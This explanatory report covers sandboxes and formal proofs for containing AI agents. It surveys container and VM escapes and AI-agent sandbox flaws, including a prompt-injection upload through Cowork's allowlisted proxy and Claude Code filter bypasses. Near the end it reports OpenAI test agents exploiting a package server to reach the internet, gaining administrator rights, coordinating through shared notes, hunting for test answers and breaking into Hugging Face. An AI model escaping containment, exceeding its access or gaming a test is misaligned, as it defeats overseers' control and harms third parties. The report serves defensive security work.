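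### Attackers on board a helicopter

In 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called HACMS that tested whether proofs protect software from attackers. Hired attackers easily took control of the original version of a small drone. Engineers then rebuilt its software with formal methods and did similar work on Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

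In 2015 the attackers got full administrator rights inside a Linux virtual machine on the helicopter's mission computer. The virtual machine handled a camera, and seL4 separated it from the more important software. The attackers had six weeks and could crash the virtual machine, but they could not get out of it or disturb the rest of the system.

An AI agent in a virtual machine starts from much the same position, since it can often do whatever it likes inside it. The exercise was a single team's attempt, made before AI tools for finding vulnerabilities existed, so the team's failure proves little by itself. The exercise is useful because it tested what the proof assumed, such as that the engineers had configured seL4 correctly. The engineers had not proved all of the helicopter's software correct. The camera kept running on ordinary Linux, and the verified kernel limited the harm that Linux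 could do.

### Proofs written by AI

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing important open-source software.

Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with small test programs for the fuzzer to run. The project turned these tests into theorems, and for 239 of them Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all.

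EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems apply to single-threaded programs running on a model of a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and assumed Linux behaviour. They cover only the code that the test programs reach. Claude had to patch bugs in some libraries first, so those proofs apply to the patched versions. It could not prove some other targets.

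The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports a total that averages about 750,000 lines per test program, nearly four times the length of the seL4 proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, perhaps because of a different counting method. The length hardly matters to the user, because only the proof checker has to process the proofs.

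But the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas the new theorems show only that the libraries do not fail in certain ways. Accepting a forbidden hostname doesn't make a proxy crash, so a proxy that does this could still pass all of these proofs. Still, the proofs offer a way to remove memory errors from the C libraries that a proxy imports, without the considerable work of rewriting them in Rust.

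Most people also run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to exit. Work began in mid-September, and the result was published on 30 October. The proof assumes that the processor matches one specific model, that the kernel does not refuse the program memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The program may also crash while starting up.

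Both projects prove things about the compiled program instead of its source code. This makes the proofs longer, but nobody has to trust the compiler. seL4's proofs now cover the compiled binary too, because an added proof shows that the binary matches the C code (see the diagram in Colias Group, 2025).

### Verified isolation in Amazon's cloud

In 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a new component of the hypervisor that separates its cloud customers' virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor can reach a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices only through this component, so Amazon could concentrate its proofs on it. Amazon now uses it on all its machines with Graviton5 processors.

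Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four proved properties:

- Nobody without authorisation can read or alter a virtual machine's private data.
- Every verified operation does what its specification requires.
- The code never fails while running.
- It makes no memory errors.

So far the proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and Amazon intends to extend them to all the major parts that affect security. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

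*Nitro Isolation Engine*, the developers' announcement, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, and slides by AWS (2026) give 330,000. The team designed the code for proof from the start. Programmers who write code first and prove it later often have to change it, as the seL4 team did.

The Nitro component is small and new, which is usually a reason for caution, but the proof makes up for some of its lack of real-world use. Amazon says it plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which matters because customers would not be able to see a mistake in the specification. An operator who rents a Graviton5 machine gets verified isolation from other customers' machines without having to prove anything. That isolation does not restrict what an agent inside the machine can send over the network.

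Isolation inside an ordinary operating system is harder to verify because there is much more code. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes work on Binder, the driver that Android apps use to communicate with one another and with the system. Tools automatically translate Binder's Rust code into Lean, and AI helps write the proofs. Where the tools cannot yet handle a feature, engineers write that part of the Lean model by hand and add automatic checks against the original code.

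### What people still found in verified systems

In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues published results from Csmith, a program that generates random C code to test compilers. Over three years they had reported more than 325 bugs in widely used and research compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed or silently produced wrong code, including the partly verified compiler CompCert. But CompCert's bugs were outside the verified part, mainly in the code that reads the C program. They found no bugs in the verified stages that optimize the program, where other compilers had many, after about six years of processor time.

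*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, in which several computers have to agree on shared data. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and disk, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. One of the eleven let a client insert extra commands into a request. None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

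AI-written proofs show the same pattern. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression program, and proved that decompressing its output always returns the original data, for inputs under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an account from April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip with another AI agent and 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime, the support code that every Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's unverified code for reading archive files.

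Proof checkers also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number found in Lean's checker and others during 2026, after AI became good at finding them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, and Breitner has since written one that comes with its own proof.

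These results are good evidence that the proved properties hold. They also show that attackers would do best to look for flaws in the connecting code, and an egress proxy is largely connecting code. A proof of the rule in allow(h, t) does not cover the library that extracts h and t from a web request. If that library and the destination server read the same request differently, the proxy may apply the rule to the wrong hostname. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

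### Which control components suit a proof

A component is suited to proof if someone can write down what it must never do without having to describe much of the operating system. This matters more than the component's size, because AI can now produce very long proofs, but people still have to judge whether the specification is right.

| Component | What a specification could require | What would remain outside the proof |
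|---|---|---|
| The egress proxy's rule | Only listed hosts get through, and only with the right token | Whether the list is wise, and whether a listed host is trustworthy |
| The credential proxy | The real token never enters the sandbox and goes only to the service it belongs to | Harmful requests that the service permits |
| The core of a hypervisor | A virtual machine can't read or change memory outside its own | Hardware faults, timing leaks and folders that the operator chose to share |
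| A system-call filter | Only listed calls reach the kernel | Flaws in the kernel code that handles the permitted calls |
| A check on shell commands | The check refuses any command that would change a protected file | The behaviour of every program that a command can start |
| A model that judges whether an action is harmful | No precise statement exists | Almost everything |

The egress and credential rules are the best candidates for custom code that is proved correct, since operators have to write them anyway and each fits on a page. An operator could write each rule in a language that supports proofs, have AI prove that the code meets its specification, and use the time saved to have colleagues look for flaws in the specification.

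A hypervisor's core also suits proof, but a single operator has little reason to write one when Amazon and the seL4 project already have. The check on shell commands suits proof as poorly as it suited custom code, because its specification would have to cover every program a command can start.

### Proof for code that already exists

Established programs can now benefit from proof as well. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind report using AI to prove security properties of libsignal, the encryption code of the messaging service Signal, without modifying it. One of these properties is that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

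The proof has about 6.5 million lines and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to trust those 26,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading them once would take 87 hours, compared with seven for the 2,000-line proxy. Others can reuse the description of the processor, but the specification of a complicated protocol will always be long. Small components still have an advantage, because their specifications are shorter and people are more likely to notice what is missing.

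Even an unfinished proof can improve an old program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They tested each copy against the original before proving anything about it. With 16% of CPython done, the work had led to 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described flaws that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the copies, so they do not prove the C code correct, but the bugs are in CPython itself and its developers can fix them.

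Size still limits which programs can realistically be proved correct. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only where there are concrete plans for people to adopt the verified version. Bubblewrap is well under that limit, the 300,000-line tool from the earlier examples is over it, and the Linux kernel is far over it. Programs that large can instead follow SeKVM's approach, which keeps the established code but moves control of the most important boundary into a small core that is proved correct.

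Anyone who relies on a proof must also keep it up to date. *libshrincs* (2026), which describes a small C library for digital signatures, notes that a change to the code may require a new proof, and argues that no production cryptographic library should depend on one company's AI model for new proofs. An operator with a verified proxy faces the same problem at every release. Proofs are therefore easiest to maintain for components that rarely change, such as a one-page access rule or an old tool that receives only security fixes.

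## What do past sandbox escapes show?

Few barriers around AI agents have been proven secure, so much of the evidence about them comes from failures of similar barriers. In a sandbox escape, a program manages to read, change or run something outside its sandbox. Cloud companies and browser makers have dealt with escapes for about three decades, and most cases did not involve AI agents.

### Containers and the program that starts them

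The Linux kernel enforces a container's limits, but another program, the container runtime, sets them up first. The most common runtime is runc, which Docker released in 2015. It has tens of thousands of lines of Go, a memory-safe language.

runc usually works with administrator rights on files that the container's contents can influence, and its best-known escapes all arose there. In 2019 its developers fixed a flaw that let a container alter the runc program on the host. Every earlier version had it, and the repair made runc start from a protected copy of itself. In January 2024 they fixed another, about three years old, in which runc left a folder of the host open when it started a container. The new version closes such leftovers and checks that the container begins in a folder of its own.

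In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) announced three more escapes. In each case, runc relied on a file name while the container could change what the name pointed to, so runc applied a protection in the wrong place. Two of the flaws affected every known version of runc, so they were about ten years old. The repair took more than 20 patches, and the developers also checked every place where runc writes to a file. One flaw was a stronger form of a 2019 flaw whose original fix had been limited. The developers had discussed this kind of attack in public, but someone reported the flaw before they had finished a fuller repair.

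Sarai calls these "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and warned the developers of other runtimes. Two of those runtimes, crun (written in C) and youki (written in Rust), had similar flaws, so neither using a different language nor writing the code from scratch had prevented them. An operator who writes their own small runtime could easily repeat the mistake.

The flaws mattered only to people who ran container images from untrusted sources or let others choose certain settings. User namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a container's administrator no special powers on the host, would have blocked two of the three. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without this feature insecure.

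### Kernel flaws and Google's rewards

A container depends on the kernel even if its runtime is perfect. Google pays researchers who break out of containers on a test system. It received nine submissions in three months and paid more than $175,000 for them (Vela, 2022). By June 2023, it had received 42 kernel exploits and paid $1.8 million (Google, 2023). Researchers could also have attacked Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, but every successful attack up to August 2022 exploited a kernel flaw, according to Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit*.

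About 60% of the exploits submitted to Google in one year used io_uring, a feature for faster reading and writing that was added to the Linux kernel in 2019. Every exploit that got past Google's additional defences also used it. Linux was more than 30 years old by then, but io_uring was only about four. Google restricted the use of io_uring in its own products rather than wait for it to mature.

Programs have also escaped through flaws in old kernel code. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) describes GhostLock, a memory error that had been in every major Linux distribution since 2011 and allowed a container escape. Google paid $92,337 for it. gHale's *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (2026) reports that researchers at Seoul National University received the same amount for another kernel flaw.

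### Virtual machines: QEMU and Firecracker

A virtual machine on Linux usually depends on two pieces of software. KVM, part of the kernel, uses processor features to run the guest system and keep its memory separate. A second program, the virtual machine monitor, simulates the guest's disk, network card and other devices. The established monitor is QEMU, first released in 2003. It has more than 1.4 million lines of code, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work*.

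In May 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a memory error in QEMU's simulated floppy disk controller. The code dated from 2004. Hardly anyone needed a virtual floppy drive by 2015, but QEMU included the controller by default, and removing the drive from a machine's settings did not always remove the controller. A small change fixed the error by keeping data within the space reserved for it. Like Log4Shell, VENOM was in a feature that most users didn't need but attackers could reach. QEMU still has such flaws, and Calif's *MAD Bugs* described another escape in April 2026.

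Amazon built Firecracker to run many customers' programs on shared machines. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*, explain that they started from crosvm, Google's existing virtual machine monitor, and removed more than half of its code. The result had 96% fewer lines than QEMU, and *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of their research paper, puts it at about 50,000 lines of Rust. Firecracker is small partly because it was cut down from existing code, and it still uses KVM.

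Firecracker has had few published flaws. In 2019 Amazon fixed a memory error in a simulated device that lets guest and host exchange data. The error was a few months old and affected two releases. Firecracker is written in Rust, which checks for memory errors, but programmers can turn off those checks in marked sections and often need to in low-level code. In January 2026 Amazon fixed a flaw in the helper program that prepares Firecracker's restricted environment. Exploiting it required an account on the host, so a guest could not have used it to escape.

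### How a small monitor depends on a large kernel

A flaw in the host's kernel can let a guest out of a Firecracker virtual machine even if Firecracker's 50,000 lines of code have none, because the host's kernel handles the guest's request both before and after Firecracker does. When a program in the guest saves a file, for example, the guest's own kernel deals with the file's name and permissions, then writes a block of data to what appears to be a disk. The processor then hands control to KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, and KVM notifies Firecracker. Firecracker checks the request and calls the host's kernel to write the block to an ordinary file that serves as the disk.

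Researchers found several such flaws in 2026. *Januscape* (Paganini, 2026) reports a memory error that had been in KVM since August 2010 and let a guest corrupt the host kernel's memory on both Intel and AMD processors. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Fixed kernels came out in early July. The flaw threatened only hosts that let guests run their own virtual machines, a feature that many operators can leave off. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* describes a separate flaw that was in the same area of KVM from July 2020 to July 2026. VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* describes a third, in the version of KVM for ARM processors.

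A flaw outside both KVM and the virtual machine monitor can be enough to let an attacker escape. In August 2026 the hosting company Vercel offered a total of $1 million to people who could break out of its sandbox, which runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine (ITPro, *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*). *PwnEscape*, by Yibelo, reports a flaw in the host kernel's networking code, which handles the packets a guest sends. The researchers demonstrated a full escape on their own KVM system, and theirs was the only report in the programme that Vercel rated critical.

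### gVisor and the code it still uses

gVisor's program for handling a container's system calls, the Sentry, works as a second kernel but runs without the first one's powers. gVisor has hundreds of thousands of lines of Go, which makes it several times as large as Firecracker and far smaller than Linux. Google had already built a public cloud service on it by 2019, as Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, note.

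gVisor's developers fixed two early flaws within months of its release in May 2018. In August they changed gVisor's own filter to stop allowing a system call that could have let an attacker rename files on the host. In November they fixed an error that let a program overwrite the memory of privileged processes inside the sandbox, but not escape the sandbox.

Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, measured how much of the host's kernel these barriers use. They ran four simple workloads (computation, network traffic, memory allocation and file writing) for ten minutes each and recorded which lines of kernel code ran.

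| | System calls to the host allowed, out of about 350 | Lines of host kernel code run | Share of 806,318 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | All | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Linux container | All but 44 | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 53, or 68 with the host's networking | 91,161 | 11.3% |

Both Firecracker and gVisor used more of the kernel than a process with no sandbox, and gVisor used slightly more than a container. gVisor repeats much of the kernel's work but still relies on the host to provide memory, store files and deliver packets. Firecracker also uses the kernel's KVM code.

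The difference in how often the code ran was much larger. In the memory test, the container called one central kernel function more than a million times, compared with 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 for Firecracker. Fewer calls help isolation only up to a point, because an attacker may need to reach a faulty line just once.

The study is a strong argument against judging a sandbox by how many system calls it permits. It is weaker evidence about escapes, because it measured the code that well-behaved programs use, and hostile programs look for other code to exploit. A hostile program inside a container can call obscure parts of the kernel that none of the four workloads touched, whereas the filters around gVisor and Firecracker block access to most of them. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that simple benchmarks only hint at security. They tested versions from early 2020, and all three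 systems have changed since.

### Java applets and vm2

Some sandboxes run untrusted code in the same process as trusted code. They rely on the rules of the programming language, rather than a kernel or processor feature, to keep the two apart.

Java applets, introduced in 1995, were small programs that a browser downloaded and ran inside a web page. Before a sensitive operation, Java's standard library was supposed to call a component named the security manager, which checked whether the operation was allowed. But the library itself had full powers, and an applet could escape through any of its thousands of functions that skipped the check or used those powers on the applet's behalf. Researchers at Princeton found ways to escape in 1996. Oracle issued emergency fixes in August 2012 and January 2013 for flaws that criminals were already using in Java 7, which was then less than two years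 old.

Attackers had by then been targeting applets for more than 15 years, so the code was battle-tested. But the library kept growing, and new functions created new ways to escape the sandbox. Browsers began to drop support around 2015, and Oracle removed applets from Java in 2026.

vm2 is a much smaller attempt at the same thing for JavaScript, with a few thousand lines of code in its core. Any object that passes between the sandbox and the host program gets a wrapper that should hide the host's own objects. More than 200,000 projects used it in 2023 and essentially two people maintained it, according to Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*. That summer its creator, Patrik Simek, ended the project. Simek wrote of "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible".

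Simek revived vm2 in October 2025, as heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports, and fixed a critical escape the following January. In May 2026, CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* reported 13 more critical flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists about 45 advisories for 2026, compared with four for 2023. Some of these are data leaks or ways to evade time limits, not full escapes. At least eight describe a way around an earlier fix.

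Several others appear only with recent versions of Node.js, the program that runs the JavaScript. Even after vm2's developers close every known route between two objects, the next version of Node.js can add another. A specialist could read vm2 in a few days, but auditing it would also require knowing nearly everything that JavaScript and Node.js allow.

Three of the vm2 advisories describe a simpler mistake. A check compared names or paths too loosely, so permission for one package also covered another with a similar name. The egress proxy that accepts notgithub.com has essentially the same flaw. OffSeq (2026) reports another flaw in the same part of vm2, fixed in September.

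People still download vm2 about 1.5 million times a week, according to Snyk. The vm2 documentation now warns that researchers will probably find more escapes, and urges users to run code from completely untrusted sources under stronger isolation, such as gVisor or Firecracker.

### Size, age and the width of the interface

The table compares these barriers. Some sizes are rough, and the last column covers only the flaws described above.

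| Component | Size | First release | What untrusted code can reach | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vm2 | A few thousand lines | 2014 | Most of JavaScript and parts of Node.js | About 45 advisories in 2026 |
| runc | Tens of thousands | 2015 | Files and settings that runc handles as administrator | Lasted about 3 to 10 years |
| Firecracker | About 50,000 | 2018 | A few simulated devices | Lasted a few months |
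| gVisor | Hundreds of thousands | 2018 | 237 system calls in 2020, answered by the Sentry | Fixed within months of release |
| QEMU | More than 1.4 million | 2003 | Many simulated devices | VENOM lasted 11 years |
| KVM | Part of Linux | 2007 | Processor and memory functions | Lasted 6 and 16 years |
| Linux kernel, as a container's barrier | 26 million in 2018 | 1991 | About 300 system calls | GhostLock lasted 15 years |
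| Java applets | Large standard library | 1995 | Much of that library | Repeated escapes until browsers dropped them |

In this table, a program's size is a poor guide to its escape record. vm2 is the smallest program and has perhaps the worst record, while gVisor is many times larger and has a much better one. Age is no better a guide, since both four-year-old io_uring and 15-year-old kernel code had flaws that let programs escape. The last column also makes Firecracker and gVisor look better than it should, because a program released in 2018 cannot contain a ten-year-old flaw.

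The width of the interface, meaning how many kinds of request untrusted code can make, fits the record better. Linux, QEMU, Java and vm2 all accept many kinds and have had many escapes, while Firecracker accepts few. The interface's position seems to matter too. vm2 shares a process with the code it is supposed to contain, and runc works as administrator on files that the container can influence. In both cases, untrusted code can change something that trusted code is about to rely on.

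A narrow interface helps less when the code behind it is complicated. KVM has a much narrower interface than the kernel as a whole, but still had several escapes in one summer. Wasmtime runs programs in WebAssembly, a format designed so that they start with access only to what the host gives them. But The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports two possible escapes caused by errors in the compiler Wasmtime uses.

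These are also only a handful of famous cases, and it's easy to call an interface wide after it has failed. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) offers some independent support. It compares five products and finds that containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines differ clearly on every architectural measure, while products of the same kind do not. That suggests choosing the kind of barrier before the product, although architectural measures are not a record of escapes.

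Operators can often narrow an interface without writing new code, by keeping established code and exposing less of it. Google restricted io_uring, hosts can refuse to let guests run their own virtual machines, and Firecracker's developers deleted most of the code they started with.

### Escapes counted without attempts

Nobody knows how often these barriers fail, because public records list escapes but not the number of deployments or serious attempts. Vm2's 1.5 million weekly downloads don't measure deployments, because they include automated builds that fetch the same package repeatedly. Firecracker handles trillions of requests a month for Amazon, but almost all come from customers who aren't trying to escape.

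Google's reward figures have the same gap. The programme treats a second submission that uses the same flaw as a duplicate and accepts exploits for flaws that are already public, so the total doesn't measure attempts or new discoveries. Vercel paid only for demonstrated breaks in its sandbox, so its results leave out everyone who tried and gave up.

Hacking contests do publish attempts. At one cloud-security event, 11 of 13 attempts (85%) succeeded, according to CyberMaterial's *ZeroDay Cloud awards big bug bounty*. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) also reports results attempt by attempt. But contestants usually arrive with an attack they have prepared for weeks, and those who found nothing don't enter. The success rate among everyone who looked for an attack could still be very low.

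Google paid $92,337 for GhostLock, a container escape, and $250,000 for Januscape, a virtual machine escape, which suggests that it expects virtual machine escapes to be harder to find. The amounts also reflect how much damage each escape would do to Google's cloud business, so their ratio does not measure relative safety.

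## Which parts failed in the sandboxes of AI agents?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside researchers published details of failures in the sandboxes of AI agents. Some failures happened during real runs, and researchers demonstrated others on their own machines. The causes were custom code, established code and misconfiguration, and several failures had more than one cause.

### An approved destination in Claude Cowork

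The most consequential incident in Anthropic's account of its three agent products involved Cowork's first egress proxy, which checked destinations but not access tokens. An outsider showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a document could get the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service.

The proxy had no coding error, but its rule was too broad. Anthropic used to treat an allowlist entry as permission to talk to a site, and now treats it as permission to use everything the site offers. The same applies to any other listed site that accepts uploads, including GitHub.

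The replacement proxy checks the token and also refuses requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because Cowork requests are indistinguishable from other customers' requests when they reach its servers. The check therefore runs on the agent's side of the hypervisor, where it is harder to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

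### Two coding errors in Claude Code's network filter

Claude Code has a different custom proxy, which failed because of ordinary programming mistakes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two of them.

An operator could set the sandbox to block all outgoing traffic, but that setting actually allowed all of it. The error lasted 37 days, from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 until an update on 26 November. Because the strictest setting gave the least protection, the error plainly violated the principle of fail-safe defaults.

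The other error was that the filter and the operating system read certain malformed hostnames differently, so the filter could approve a host on the allowlist while the operating system connected to another one. This error was in the sandbox from its release until 31 March 2026, or 162 days. Anthropic says its security team found and fixed it before the researcher Aonan Guan reported it on 3 April, while Guan dates the fix to a slightly later version. A formal proof of the comparison rule would not have revealed the error unless it also covered how the operating system reads hostnames.

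Anthropic had published the sandbox's source code so that others could audit it, yet a flaw in its central function lasted more than five months. Guan objects that Anthropic gave the hostname error no CVE number and did not mention it in the release notes. The settings error did get a CVE number, but under the name of a library that, according to Guan, most Claude Code users do not know exists. Someone who searched the CVE register for Claude Code would probably have missed both errors.

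### Sound sandboxes with incomplete rules

Another flaw arose because Anthropic gave bubblewrap, an established tool, an incomplete rule. Claude Code reads its settings from files in the project folder, and some settings can make it run commands outside the sandbox. Claude Code used bubblewrap to block changes to one of these files. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that a second settings file had no protection if it did not exist when the session began. A program in the sandbox could create that file and add commands to it, which Claude Code would run with the user's own permissions after a restart. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7 out of 10, and version 2.1.2 fixed it.

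Bubblewrap enforced exactly the rules that Claude Code gave it. The mistake was in those rules, which made a whole folder writable except for listed paths, so any path missing from the list stayed writable. Listing the paths where the agent may write is safer, because a forgotten entry then causes only an inconvenience.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code read a project's settings, and could run commands in them, before asking the user whether to trust the project. Each fix made Claude Code wait for the user's answer. A sandbox, whether custom or established, can't enforce a limit that the surrounding program hasn't applied yet.

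Other companies made similar mistakes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), by researchers at the security company Pillar, reports ways out of the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run or treat as safe.

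The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* counts seven findings and sorts them by the mistake behind them:

- A list of forbidden actions did not keep up with everything the operating system allows.
- Settings in the project folder could act as programs.
- The agent's permission check treated a command as safe because of its name and ignored the options that came with it.
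- A privileged background program outside the sandbox accepted requests from inside.

One flaw of the last type involved Docker and affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Cursor fixed its handling of project settings in version 3.0.0. OpenAI fixed a flaw in which Codex wrongly treated a Git command as safe, and paid the researchers a bounty. Google judged its two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and did not patch them. The attacks work only if a developer trusts a project that contains hidden instructions, but Pillar points out that coding agents expose developers to this risk every day.

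The sandboxes mostly held, and the weak points were the makers' decisions about which files and outside programs to trust. Those decisions count here as custom code because the makers wrote them into their products. But an operator could make the same mistake while configuring an established sandbox by hand, so these failures are hard to assign to a single cause.

### The Cowork virtual machine

In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI showed that an agent could escape Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac and read or change files across the computer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the escape combined a flaw in established code with a design decision by Anthropic. A memory error in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let an ordinary program there gain administrator rights. Anthropic had given the virtual machine read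 and write access to the Mac's file system, and Cowork relied on that same kernel to block access by anyone except the administrator.

The researchers did not need to break the hypervisor. In May, Anthropic had written that the virtual machine could access only two of the host's folders, and that two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent gained administrator rights inside it. In the version that Accomplish AI tested, the limit on host files failed. Cowork relied on a kernel to contain programs running on that same kernel, which is the weakness a virtual machine should remove.

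Linux's developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, so updating the kernel promptly could have prevented this escape. Sharing only the folder the user had selected would also have prevented it, and would have protected the rest of the Mac from the next kernel flaw.

Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 people ran Cowork locally on Macs. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no specific fix. The next version runs in the cloud by default. Anthropic describes the cloud environment as temporary, hosted on its own servers and unable to reach the user's network. In this setup, the agent cannot access the Mac's other files. People who still run Cowork locally have to harden it themselves.

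Researchers also found missing checks in other custom code around the same hypervisor. Cowork checked that the virtual machine's disk image existed and had the right version label, but NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* notes that it did not check whether anyone had altered the contents. To exploit this, an attacker needed a program already running on the user's Mac, so an agent confined to the virtual machine could not have done it alone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a background service relied on clients to stay within their own sessions instead of enforcing that limit itself. Armadin, the security company that disclosed this flaw, recommends uninstalling Claude Desktop where nobody needs Cowork.

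### The package server at OpenAI

The most serious failure of established code happened at OpenAI, during tests of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure everything they could do. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), agents could use the network only to install software packages, through a server that fetched them from the internet and kept copies. The server was Artifactory, a widely used JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

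OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to May 2026, when agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on the server. They needed no software flaw for this, because OpenAI had given them all the same credential, which let them store files. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time, but its significance did not become clear to incident responders.

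On 26 June, agents became administrators of Artifactory by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in how it renewed access tokens. Their activity overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline the next day and built a new one. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions.

Agents reached the internet through the new server just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after it came into use, by exploiting another previously unknown flaw. They then looked for the answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later.

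On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machine surrounding their sandbox. OpenAI's ordinary network controls blocked one of them when it tried to connect to the internet directly, but it then got out through Artifactory, a path that OpenAI had deliberately left open.

The Linux kernel also failed as a barrier. On 19 July, agents used a recent kernel flaw that was already public to escape from a container that ran part of Artifactory. The developers of established code can fix a flaw for everyone, but the fix protects a machine only after its operator installs it.

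### How many flaws did Artifactory have?

Sources count the flaws differently. ToolsLib (2026) repeats a count by the news site BleepingComputer of eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI in JFrog's July release. JFrog's advisory table lists 13 Artifactory flaws published on 27 July. Nine affected that release's version series, and the other four affected only older versions.

JFrog published 25 more flaws on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on 28 August, bringing the total to 43 in about a month. The same table has only 20 entries from December 2021 to January 2026. As with Android's jump in 2026, more searching probably explains most of the increase.

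At least six of the 43 flaws let a user make the server send requests to places it should not contact. They were in separate functions, five of which handle software from particular sources: Terraform, Ansible, Cargo, CocoaPods and version-control systems. An operator whose agents install only Python packages needs none of those five. JFrog rated several of the flaws medium or low. Such a flaw may be a moderate problem for an ordinary company, but it can remove the network limit altogether if the server is the only way out of a sandbox.

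The critical flaw published on 28 August could, in the default configuration, let someone with no account become an administrator. The Stack reports attacks from 1 September, four days after the fix. On 2 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It added two more Artifactory flaws on 11 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Wide use helps attackers as well as defenders because one method works against many installations, and a private proxy would not have been part of those attacks.

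JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and notes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. This is a good argument for customers facing attackers who copy known methods. It fits OpenAI's case poorly, because the agents defeated the rebuilt server through a flaw that nobody had yet reported and that had no patch.

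### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI first blocked access to Artifactory from the research system where the agents ran, then removed the Artifactory server from that system. According to OpenAI's report, it also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and at first allowed no outgoing traffic.

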